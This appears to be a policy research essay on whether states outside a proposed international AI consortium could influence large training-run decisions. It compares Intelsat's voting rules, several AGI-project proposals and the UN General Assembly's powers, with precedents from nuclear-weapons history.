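Small states were numerous enough to block a formal amendment to the treaty. An amendment had to be ratified either by two-thirds of the parties, if they also held two-thirds of the investment, or by 85% of the parties regardless of investment. Intelsat had 136 members, so 46 could have blocked an amendment by refusing to ratify it. But Intelsat's lawyers had tentatively concluded that the organization could create the subsidiary without an amendment, by interpreting the treaty in the light of modern conditions. The Board had already used this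 method to let non-signatory companies invest, and eight of them held about 4% of the shares. Small states may also have seen little point in refusing, because preserving the treaty would not have kept the customers who were already moving to cables and other satellites.

Neither Forethought nor Wear describes a case in which small users outvoted large ones on an important question, or in which the Assembly's findings stopped a rival. That is only weak evidence that small users had no influence. Wear says that for many years the market moved slowly enough for Intelsat to wait for consensus. Small members may have changed proposals during those negotiations, before anyone counted votes, and a unanimous decision looks the same whether they did that or gave in. Still, the benefits the accounts describe, universal service and equal prices, came from rules written into the treaty. There is no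 comparable evidence that later Assembly votes secured anything for small users.

### The same charter in an AI consortium

If an AI consortium copied the 1971 agreement, a state would have to buy a share to have standing, and even the minimum share of 0.05% would be expensive. For the $1 trillion training run that Forethought expects, it would be $500 million. To keep entry as easy as it was in Intelsat, the consortium would need to set a low minimum in dollars rather than as a percentage, or waive the minimum for poor states.

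Under rules like Intelsat's, members of an AI consortium would learn much more than states outside it. Intelsat had to send any party or signatory copies of its documents on request, and signatories could inspect the accounts. Outside its membership, it reported regularly only to the UN Secretary-General and the specialised agencies concerned, once a year. An AI consortium would also need to protect its models, so it would have to specify which safety evidence members were entitled to see.

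Most training runs would start and finish between the meetings of an assembly that met every two years. A third of Intelsat's members could request an extraordinary meeting, but the request did not suspend the activity that worried them. Members could also take the organisation to arbitration if they thought the Board had exceeded its authority. The tribunal's rulings were binding, and it could declare a Board decision void. But choosing the arbitrators could take about a hundred days, long enough for a training run to pass a danger threshold. Such a challenge would be of little use unless filing it automatically stopped training.

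Small members could refuse a training run only if the charter treated it like a specialised service and required their authorisation first. If the charter treated the run as part of the Board's normal responsibility for design and development, four governors with two-thirds of the votes could approve it over everyone else's objections.

Intelsat's history cannot show whether non-member states would use a voice over AI scaling decisions to urge caution. Intelsat's small users were customers who wanted wider coverage and affordable calls, so they had reasons to support expansion. A satellite that failed in orbit did little harm to people on the ground, so these users never had to choose between a more powerful system and their own safety.

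A member that disliked the rules could withdraw on three months' notice. It might not need to, because the agreement did not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security, and governments built their own military systems alongside Intelsat's. If an AI treaty had the same exemption, a member could call a training run a military project and continue it after the assembly had refused it.

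## Seats and shares for non-members in AI consortium proposals

Forethought's proposed AGI project adopts Intelsat's weighted voting but leaves out its assembly, so no body would give each state one vote. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share a reserved 10%, and later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be allocated according to equity, except that companies and individuals would get no votes.

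Most decisions need only a simple majority of votes, which the US has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the plan's main text, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' condition.

### Counting the votes

The founders hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds needed to pass a major decision. The narrow margin may be an accident of round numbers, but it means that everyone else, with 33%, cannot block a decision when the founders agree.

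Those outside the founding group gain influence if the founders split. Suppose the eight smaller founders hold 1.875% each. If one of them opposes a major decision, the remaining founders together have 65.1% and need outside support to pass it.

That assumes countries buy the whole 23% and the reserved shares carry votes. If some shares carry no votes, and two-thirds means two-thirds of the votes that holders can cast, the balance shifts towards the founders:

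| Who buys the 23% | Do the reserved shares vote? | US | All founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 67% | 33% |
| Countries | No | 58% | 74% | 26% |
| Half countries, half companies | Yes | 59% | 76% | 24% |
| Companies | Yes | 68% | 87% | 13% |
| Companies | No | 78% | 100% | 0% |

In the last two rows the US has more than two-thirds of the votes. It might also start with that large a majority, because unsold shares presumably carry no votes either. Under the main text it would still need the support of five other founders, but under the appendix it could pass major decisions alone.

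The founder condition restrains the US, but it can also leave non-founders' votes with no effect. In the second row there are 90 votes, so a major decision needs 60. The US and five other founders, just enough to meet the founder condition, already have 61.4. If the smaller founders hold equal shares, no non-founder's vote could ever change the outcome.

It therefore matters whether the reserved 10% of shares carry votes, but the plan leaves this unclear. Forethought lists these shares under vote distribution and withholds votes only from companies and individuals, which suggests that they do. But in the draft treaty, influence over decisions is one of the additional benefits that only members receive. On that reading, the reserved shares provide only dividends.

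If countries outside the founding group vote, half of their 10% of the votes is divided equally among them and half by population. If all UN members outside the group were in good standing, Tuvalu would have about 0.03% of the votes and India about 1%. That is a reasonable compromise between counting states and counting people. India would still not get a seat on the board of governors, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment and India would have invested nothing. Small investors in Intelsat could combine their shares to qualify for a seat, but Forethought's proposal has no such provision.

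### Which majority a training run needs

Neither version of Forethought's plan lists starting, enlarging or continuing a training run as a major decision. The major decisions it lists are which company develops the AI, what values the AI should follow, when to deploy a model or release its parameters, and whether to amend the treaty. The lists may be incomplete, since Forethought says only that major decisions "include" these items. But the draft treaty leaves all other decisions to a simple majority, so the US could probably start a training run with its own 52%, even if every other shareholder objected.

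The main restraint would be a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for what safeguards development requires as AI becomes more capable. Adopting one takes two-thirds of the votes, so the US would need 14.7 percentage points from others. In return, they could demand, for example, a new two-thirds vote before every training run above a certain size. Their bargaining power depends on whether training can begin without an adopted policy, which the draft does not specify. If it cannot, holders of just over a third of the votes can hold out for strict terms; otherwise, the US has little reason to compromise.

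A high voting threshold favours caution only when the vote is on whether to go ahead. Suppose tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and everyone except the US wants to stop. If continuing needs two-thirds, the run ends, because the US has only 52%. If stopping needs two-thirds, the run continues, because the others have only 48%. The draft treaty makes enforcement of the project's agreements a major decision. If the scaling policy is one of those agreements, the US could prevent its enforcement. (Forethought adds shut-off switches and divided model weights as a safeguard against the US, but only founders would control them.)

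*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which deals with a purely American project, recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. At formal checkpoints, development could proceed only after staff had made a positive case that it was safe. Foreign governments have no place on this board, but a consortium could adopt the same rule and let non-member states appoint some of the experts.

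### Who decides on good standing

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train models above 10²⁷ operations without permission, and has not carried out cyber attacks or "other aggressive action" against members. The project decides by a two-thirds vote whether a country qualifies. The founders could make that decision without any other country's support, and the draft provides no appeal.

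These criteria offer some protection against arbitrary treatment, since a government's votes do not affect whether it exceeds a compute limit. But "aggressive action" could plausibly cover a refusal to export chips or raw materials. The project may also change the compute limit, and a national laboratory could exceed a lower one without changing its plans.

A country that lost its good standing would lose its shares and all AI-related trade. If its hospitals and schools had come to depend on the project's models, its government would have a strong reason not to oppose the founders, possibly even without an explicit threat.

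### The case for benefits instead of votes

Forethought calls the founding group unjust but defends it mainly on grounds of feasibility. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that global democratic control would require the US to give up a great deal of power, and that pressing for it might lead the US to build AGI alone. It also argues that one vote per country would be unfair to people in large countries, because around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US.

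This is a good argument against copying Intelsat's assembly, but not against more modest changes. If all the shares voted, moving one percentage point from the smaller founders to the reserved block would give everyone else 34%, enough to block a major decision. The US would keep its majority and its veto. Adding large training runs to the list of major decisions would be a bigger concession for the US, though it already accepts that restriction for deployment.

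Forethought also worries about authoritarian governments. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. This may be a reason to deny votes to particular governments, but it is a poor reason to exclude non-members in general. Many are democracies, and people's views on how their own country should be governed reveal little about how their leaders would judge the risk of a training run.

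Another argument is about moral diversity. Forethought estimates that going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only one more. Counting this way may make sense for diversity, since the last billion people probably hold few values that nobody else shares, but it does not work for risk. The founding countries have about 760 million people, so roughly nine in ten of the people exposed to a global catastrophe live elsewhere. If each person stood to lose the same amount, outsiders' total loss, L_o, would be about ten times the members' loss, L_m.

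Forethought proposes offering outsiders benefits and assurances, partly because frightened governments might steal models, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. These risks give members good reason to satisfy powerful outsiders, but much less reason to satisfy countries that could do none of these things.

The arrangement would be temporary, and the members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought expects AI to help them negotiate better, but it also thinks the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. Outsiders would then be negotiating after the most dangerous training runs, with little bargaining power left. The lead of a project that had just built AGI would probably be growing, unlike the American lead in satellites.

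### Consultation, lower tiers and a council of two

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US, its allies and AI companies in which even members would have little formal power. Belfield considers requiring unanimity, giving each state one vote, and basing votes partly on funding. He thinks all of these risk deadlock or the US being outvoted, so the US government would more likely consult its allies and then decide for itself.

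The allies could still withdraw. Each new computing cluster and training run would be a separate stage, with a decision every one to two years on whether to proceed, so the allies could object at the right time by refusing to pay for the next stage. But a state outside the partnership has no contribution to withhold. Belfield notes the argument that everyone should share the benefits because everyone shares some of the risk, and he leaves the bargaining power of poorer countries for further research.

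*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European-led laboratory whose member governments would approve significant scaling decisions after recommendations from an independent expert board. Votes could depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Certain strategic decisions, such as whether to expand the membership, could also need a supermajority of the founders.

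Under the proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues, only full members would vote. Partial members would pay less and take part in less sensitive work. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could join some programmes, but their governments would have no say. The governing board would owe a duty to the citizens of participating countries and would have no formal external oversight. The laboratory would plan in advance which new checks to add once AI reached specified capabilities, which could help outsiders later. These checks could include an external review of training runs, although the proposal does not suggest one.

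In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an earlier plan that promised wider membership, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one organisation a global monopoly on advanced AI, with a credible commitment that all countries could take part. They argued that developing countries would probably suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems, and that membership would let these countries influence how the technology developed. But they set out no voting rule for this. Many countries would join the ban on other projects, but few would take part in the most advanced research. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that did not sign.

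*Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a form of democratic oversight, in which innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe and beneficial. How democratic this would be depends on which leaders take part and what happens when they disagree.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt instead of a joint project because it thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. Other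 parties chosen by the council could join its debates and receive the sensitive information they needed to take part, but they could not vote. Countries outside the agreement could not have large numbers of AI chips.

This leaves about 190 states without a vote, yet it might protect them better than Forethought's reserved shares would. Training cannot begin unless the US and China both agree, so the other states need only one of them to be cautious. If both want to go ahead, nobody else can stop them. The protection is also weaker once a run has started. A technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities, but each council member can veto its decisions, so as the draft stands, the US or China could apparently cancel a pause in its own laboratory.

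### Buying a voice

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of a host country, such as the US. People and governments around the world could gain influence by buying shares on the stock market. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country. Bostrom does not have very high confidence in the model and offers it as an option to compare with others.

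The company might issue several classes of share. In Bostrom's example, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten, and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but the other two might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI.

Suppose a company has 990 million class A shares and 10 million class C shares. The class C shareholders own 1% of the company but have 91% of the votes. A foreign government that owned a fifth of the company, all in class A shares, would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom gives his numbers only as an illustration. He would prefer votes to be widely distributed, but the model does not guarantee this.

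Shareholders normally elect directors rather than approve particular projects. The host government could shut down work on more advanced models until the company met its safety standards. Other governments could regulate the company's products at home, put diplomatic pressure on the host or use whatever rights a treaty gave them. If the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that duty. As a last resort, they might seize data centres on their own territory. Most of these measures would do little to stop a training run in another country.

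Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence under the investment model, but he thinks the realistic alternatives would probably give them even less. A nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The investment model is slightly more equal by this measure, but a person with no shares has no vote in either case. Governments or charities could buy shares for the poor if they had the money and chose to do so.

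Equity can also weaken an outsider's interest in restraint, especially under Forethought's plan, in which the project sells equity in stages to finance successive training runs. A country that wanted votes so it could slow the project down would have to help pay for the next run.

### What outsiders would learn

Under Forethought's proposal, non-members must show that they are not training large models, but the project doesn't have to show them evidence about its own training. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research thoroughly before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries. Petropoulos and colleagues propose publishing parts of the laboratory's internal audits, though these might not come out in time to affect a particular training run.

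Belfield suggests giving adversaries redacted versions of the partnership's pre-training risk assessments and pre-deployment evaluations, to dissuade them from attacking. The partnership has no such reason to reassure a country that poses no threat, although sending it the same documents would take very little effort.

A company listed on an American stock exchange would have to disclose information to its investors. Bostrom counts this as a drawback for AI companies because competitors would see the information too. He suggests exemptions from disclosure rules, or a listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise disclosure. Foreigners could then still buy shares, but they would know less about the risks the company was taking.

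Non-members could also help estimate those risks, though none of these provisions gives them that role. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a risk monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint. If non-member governments could appoint part of such a team, they would have some influence over that estimate even without a vote on the training run.

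### Keeping a voice after winning it

A partial member or outsider that won a vote in the laboratory proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues might not be able to use it freely. They propose penalties for misconduct that range from suspended voting rights to expulsion, and the most serious breaches include "deliberate obstruction" of the laboratory's mission. Members need some defence against a government that joins only to cause trouble, but those who wanted to proceed with training runs could see a government that repeatedly voted against them on safety grounds in much the same way.

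The reserved shares in Forethought's proposal would be even less secure than the position of Intelsat's small members, who could at least block a formal amendment. Amending the treaty in Forethought's proposal is a major decision, and the founders' own 67% of the vote would be enough to abolish the shares.

Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its initial training. They set a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. A consortium that adopted a similar definition could not avoid a vote by describing a large new stage of training as an improvement to an old system. It could still make that system more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without a vote by using better prompts or software tools, because these leave the model's parameters unchanged.

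## Oversight by the UN General Assembly

Almost every state outside an AI consortium would already have a vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, so the nine founders in Forethought's plan would hold less than 5% of the votes, compared with 67% in their own project. Several proposals would involve the UN in governing advanced AI, but none of the main ones would let the Assembly stop a training run, elect a joint project's board or approve its budget. The UN Charter only lets the Assembly recommend that a state stop a training run. An Assembly vote could bind a consortium only if the consortium's members agreed to this in a treaty.

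### What the proposals ask of the Assembly

The Assembly's former presidents, who meet as the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA), convened a panel of nine experts on AGI, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), the Spanish version of its report, calls for the Assembly to hold a session on AGI. States would discuss an observatory to track research and warn governments, a certification system for safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

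The convention comes closest to dealing with scaling decisions. It would set "red lines or tripwires on AGI development" (English text quoted in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, dw2, 2025) and could require joint research facilities for higher-risk systems. But the panel does not explain who would decide that a project had crossed a tripwire. The Assembly's role would be to hold the debate that started the process.

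Even that debate is hard to arrange. A special session needs a request from the Security Council or a majority of UN members (97 states). The panel had submitted its report to the Assembly's president by the end of May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). A year later, the panel's chair, Jerome Glenn, still listed a request for the session as a discussion item in his slides for the former presidents, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026).

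In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) recommend that the UN build norms and consensus rather than regulate, because it is slow, has few technical experts and has little authority over private developers. The UN would consult every region about how much risk from AI is acceptable, and would "advocate for the halting of dangerous research". They hoped member states would endorse the consultation at the Assembly's 2023 session. They also helped write the MAGIC proposal for a single global laboratory, which includes no Assembly organ.

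The Canadian think tank CIGI has proposed a council, separate from the General Assembly, that could refuse a training run. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) divides AI systems into four tiers of risk. Only a joint laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until better safeguards existed. The laboratory could train a model above the limit for licensed developers only "where authorized by the council on recommendation of the agency", and only if the potential global benefits justified it.

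This is a check on scaling, but how much it would help non-member states depends on who sits on the council. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a "legitimate and globally representative process" for decisions about global risks, but they do not specify the council's membership or voting rule. They also suggest that a core group of states could adopt the scheme first.

Another of their rules might help outsiders even without a vote. When scientists disagree about a system's risk, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. In the earlier example of experts who disagreed about a run, members who gave outsiders equal weight would have to stop if the outsiders' 4% estimate counted as reasonable.

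*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council. A new agency would adjust the compute limits and could lift the ban on the largest systems once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. The Assembly would have no role in this decision either.

| Proposal | The Assembly's role | Who would decide on dangerous training |
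|---|---|---|
| UNCPGA | Holds a session on AGI | Left to a future convention or agency |
| Hausenloy and Dennis | Endorses a consultation on acceptable risk | Developers and national regulators |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | None | A council, on an agency's recommendation |
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | None | The consortium, with no stated voting rule |
| Miotti | None | A new agency |

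Many of these plans borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but that model does little to strengthen the Assembly. The agency sends the Assembly an annual report, but inspectors' findings go to the agency's own board. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes a board of 35 states, 22 of them elected by the agency's members. The board can refer a violation to the Security Council, but the agency has no authority to act against the violating state.

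### Powers under the Charter

Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter let the Assembly discuss any matter within the UN's scope and make recommendations to states or to the Security Council. Article 14 covers any situation the Assembly considers likely to impair "the general welfare", which could easily include a dangerous training run. The Assembly could therefore urge a consortium to pause, but the consortium would have no legal duty to obey. If the matter required action, Article 11 would oblige the Assembly to refer it to the Security Council, where the US, China and three other states have vetoes.

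The Assembly's decisions do bind states when they concern the UN itself. Under Article 17, it sets the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members. It could close a UN laboratory by withholding money, but not a project that states fund directly. The UN's regular budget for 2025 was about $3.7 billion, less than half a percent of the cost of the training run that Forethought expects. If the consortium became a specialised agency of the UN, like the World Health Organization, the Assembly could examine its administrative budget but only make recommendations about it.

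Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, including recommendations on peace and security. Most other questions need a simple majority. Only votes for and against count, so abstentions and absences reduce the number of votes needed to pass a resolution.

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question. It could ask whether states may lawfully impose a risk of global catastrophe on others by training an AI system. But the Court took almost 28 months, from March 2023 to July 2025, to answer the Assembly's request for an opinion on climate change. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time, so the Assembly would have to ask well before any particular training run, and its question would have to cover all training above a certain level of risk.

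An answer from the International Court of Justice might not settle the matter. In 1994 the Assembly asked the Court whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons or threaten to. The Court replied in 1996 that this would generally be unlawful, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme cases of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. A consortium that saw itself in a race with a hostile power would probably claim the same exception.

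Advisory opinions do not bind states, but states can agree in advance to treat them as decisive. The UN's 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities does this for disputes between the UN and its members. A consortium treaty could include a similar clause. It would be most useful for disputes about what the charter meant, such as whether a new stage of training counted as a scaling decision. The clause would not help the Court judge how dangerous the training was.

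### What a treaty would have to add

To give the Assembly a binding vote, the consortium's members would have to promise not to start or continue a training run past a danger threshold until the Assembly had approved it. This duty would come from their treaty rather than the UN Charter, so a state that had not joined the consortium would remain free to train its own models. The Assembly would also have to accept the task.

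The treaty could not change how the Assembly votes. In 1955 the International Court of Justice advised that the Assembly should use the Charter's rules when it supervised South West Africa, although the League of Nations had required unanimity for the same work. So the Assembly could not count votes by population for the consortium's benefit, but the treaty could specify what result the consortium would accept as approval. Its drafters would have a wide choice:

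| Rule in the consortium's treaty | States needed to stop a run if all 193 vote |
|---|---|
| Continuing needs two-thirds | 65 |
| Continuing needs a simple majority | 97 |
| Stopping needs a simple majority | 97 |
| Stopping needs two-thirds | 129 |

The first rule would protect outsiders most strongly, but it would also let a very small part of humanity decide. The 65 least populous UN members together have roughly 1% of the world's people. With low turnout, even fewer states could block the run. If only 119 voted for or against, 40 would be enough.

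Under a procedure it adopted in 1950, the Assembly can call an emergency special session within 24 hours when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. Giving delegates enough time and expertise to judge the evidence is harder than meeting quickly. The treaty could ask the Assembly to set up a permanent committee with technical staff, and keep training suspended until the committee had reported. If the consortium could resume training after a fixed period without an answer, its members could delay the vote until the period ended.

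The treaty would also need to prevent the members from undoing this arrangement. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can give rights to states outside it. If the parties intended such a right to be irrevocable, they cannot withdraw it without those states' consent. A consortium treaty could therefore state that non-members' right to an Assembly vote is irrevocable. A member might still leave the consortium and train AI systems alone.

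### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a recommendation

The UN's first attempt to control a dangerous technology closely resembled the plans for an AI consortium. In January 1946 the Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission, which was made up of the Security Council's members and Canada and reported to the Council. In June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. Under his plan, the US would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation.

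The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A Soviet veto blocked the plan in the Security Council in June 1948. The Assembly endorsed it that November by 40 votes to 6, but the Soviet Union continued its own programme and tested a bomb in August 1949. The Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

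The Assembly's large majority could not make either power give up its weapons. The vote is also not good evidence of independent oversight, because many of the UN's 58 members at the time were American allies supporting one great power's plan against another's.

The people of the Marshall Islands had a more direct route to the UN because the US administered the islands under a UN trusteeship. The US also tested nuclear weapons there. On 1 March 1954 a thermonuclear test at Bikini, about two and a half times as powerful as expected, spread radioactive fallout over inhabited atolls. In April a group of Marshallese petitioned the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised such territories, for an immediate end to the tests. If the US judged further tests absolutely necessary, they wanted it to move people and their possessions to safety first, teach them how to protect themselves, and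 pay those who had to leave.

The Trusteeship Council replied in July, recommending that if the US considered more tests necessary for world peace and security, it should take precautions to ensure that nobody in the territory came to harm again. This granted the islanders' second request and left the first to the US. The US had carried out three tests between the petition and the reply. It carried out another 50 in the islands in 1956 and 1958, and stopped when it began a moratorium with Britain and the Soviet Union.

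The Marshallese had a formal right to petition, clear evidence of harm and a UN body with a duty to consider their welfare, which is more than states outside an AI consortium would start with. Their petition may have made the US more careful, which would have helped the islanders somewhat, but it did not change the decision to continue nuclear testing. Half the Trusteeship Council's members administered territories themselves, so they had reason to avoid setting strict limits on administrators.

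In 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would explode a 50-megaton bomb, more powerful than any before it. Fallout could reach other countries, and the date was close. On 27 October the Assembly voted 87 to 11 to appeal to the Soviet government not to go ahead. The Soviet Union exploded the bomb three days later.

The General Assembly's vote against a planned Soviet nuclear test is probably the closest historical parallel to an Assembly vote on a scaling decision. States outside the programme knew roughly what the Soviet Union planned, objected in time and won the vote by a huge margin, but the vote was not binding. Repeated criticism at the UN may have helped to produce the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, though the US, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it themselves after years of testing. Such slow pressure would be much less useful if a single training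 run could cause a catastrophe.

### Debates after a veto

The Assembly gained an automatic chance to question powerful states in April 2022, when it adopted Resolution 76/262 without a vote. The resolution requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council, so the Assembly does not need to agree each time that the veto deserves one. The state that cast the veto can speak first. The resolution also invites the Security Council to send a special report at least 72 hours before the debate.

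The first of these debates took place that June, after China and Russia had vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Both explained their positions, but they and the US have kept using the veto. Permanent members cast more than a dozen more vetoes by the end of 2025. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the North Korean sanctions. The Assembly debated the veto in April, but the panel closed at the end of that month. Eleven countries later set up a monitoring team outside the UN.

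The number of vetoes deterred by the prospect of a debate is unknown, because a state that privately decides against a veto leaves little evidence. But the debates have not made vetoes rare. Their main benefit so far is that a government that casts a veto must either defend it in front of the states it affects or be seen declining to do so.

A consortium could copy the automatic trigger in Resolution 76/262 more easily than it could accept a binding vote. Its charter could require a written explanation and an Assembly debate whenever members proposed to cross a danger threshold. The resolution provides for debate only after a veto. For AI, the debate would have to come before training resumed, and the explanation would need to include the estimated risk and the alternatives considered. Otherwise delegates would be discussing a decision members had already carried out, with little evidence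 to challenge it.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2025 the General Assembly set up two UN bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, and limited their work to non-military AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, had recommended institutions of this kind but left open whether the world needed an AI agency. The panel writes an annual report that synthesises existing research. It has no power to inspect a laboratory or an unreleased model.

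On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and objected to UN attempts to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

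The US had not always opposed Assembly action on AI. Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* lists an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI alongside a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capabilities. The Assembly adopted the American resolution unanimously in March 2024. That resolution placed no limit on American developers, and neither does the panel. If an American government regards a panel with no regulatory power as overreach, it is very unlikely to let the Assembly block American training runs.

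The vote does show that the Assembly can appoint experts over American objections. That power might be more useful than another resolution calling for safe AI if a consortium agreed to admit some of those experts to its risk assessments. Without that access, the experts could only study what developers chose to publish.

The panel released its first assessment in July 2026, the week before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. In a United Nations transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres describes it as honest about AI's promise and clear about its potential harms. In a comment that Glenn quoted in May, Bengio, one of the co-chairs, regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI, although one group covered misalignment and related safety problems. He said that most members worried more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and he expected the report to mention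 deception by AI but not the loss of control that could follow. Resistance came from members with links to industry as well as from ordinary academics.

Those other concerns are legitimate and already affect people in many countries, but they would not help the Assembly much in deciding whether to allow a particular training run. The Dialogue has a similarly broad agenda. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) identified three problems for it: unequal benefits, control of the infrastructure behind AI, and incompatible national rules.

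Thousands of people took part in the Dialogue in Geneva, and governments and others sent about 1,600 written contributions, according to the opening session in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. PassBlue's essay *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) criticised the UN for concentrating on demand for AI and neglecting oversight of its supply. That criticism seems right about scaling, since the Dialogue has no procedure for reviewing a developer's plans. It is due to meet again in New York in 2027, and developers will probably have completed many more training runs by then.

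### Legitimacy, blocs and refusal

The UNCPGA panel thinks that only the UN is currently well placed to bring all nations into the process. Hausenloy and Dennis add that most UN members have no stake in the success of the leading laboratories, so they are freer to pressure those laboratories. These are good reasons to hold the debate in the Assembly, but states' formal equality there does not mean that they already have equal influence over AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant international work on AI, and that its commitments are mostly non-binding.

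Forethought's objection that one vote per country is unfair to people in large countries applies here too. The unfairness matters much more if a small group of states can refuse a technology that billions of people want than if the Assembly asks for information, which does people in large countries very little harm.

Outsiders would also hold almost all of the Assembly's votes. An Assembly veto would stop members from disregarding outsiders, but if outsiders voted purely for their own interests, they would refuse some runs that were worthwhile for members and outsiders taken together, such as the one with a 0.5% risk in the earlier example.

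Many governments might vote with their bloc instead of judging each training run on its merits. The Group of 77, which has more than 130 developing countries, could reach a two-thirds majority alone if all its members voted together. Its members have very different interests in AI, and some might trade their votes on a training run for support on debt or a regional conflict. Rich states could also offer aid in return for votes. Blocs help small delegations share expertise, but a bloc's vote is weak evidence that each member has examined the risk separately.

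If the consortium could continue until the Assembly told it to stop, deadlock in the Assembly would favour the consortium's members. If the consortium needed approval first, deadlock would protect non-members from the training run, but it could also delay medicines or safety research that they wanted.

The greatest obstacle is getting powerful states to accept the arrangement. China has been more sympathetic to a UN role than the US. Hausenloy and Dennis quote China's ambassador telling the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* calls for a UN-centred system. But supporting international control in general does not commit China to letting the Assembly stop a Chinese training run. China would also find it easier to support a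 strong Assembly while outside the consortium than after joining.

States without frontier developers would give up less by accepting Assembly approval, and they might form a consortium under that rule. But if the US and China stayed outside, the Assembly would have its strongest powers over the project furthest from the frontier.

### What an approval clause would change

If members did accept a clause requiring Assembly approval, nearly every outside state would get a vote without having to buy a share, which is a large improvement on Intelsat's rules. Taiwan would still have no vote, since it is not a UN member. Poor states could lose their votes under Article 19 of the Charter if they fell two years behind on their UN dues. At the February meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to bring their arrears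 below that limit.

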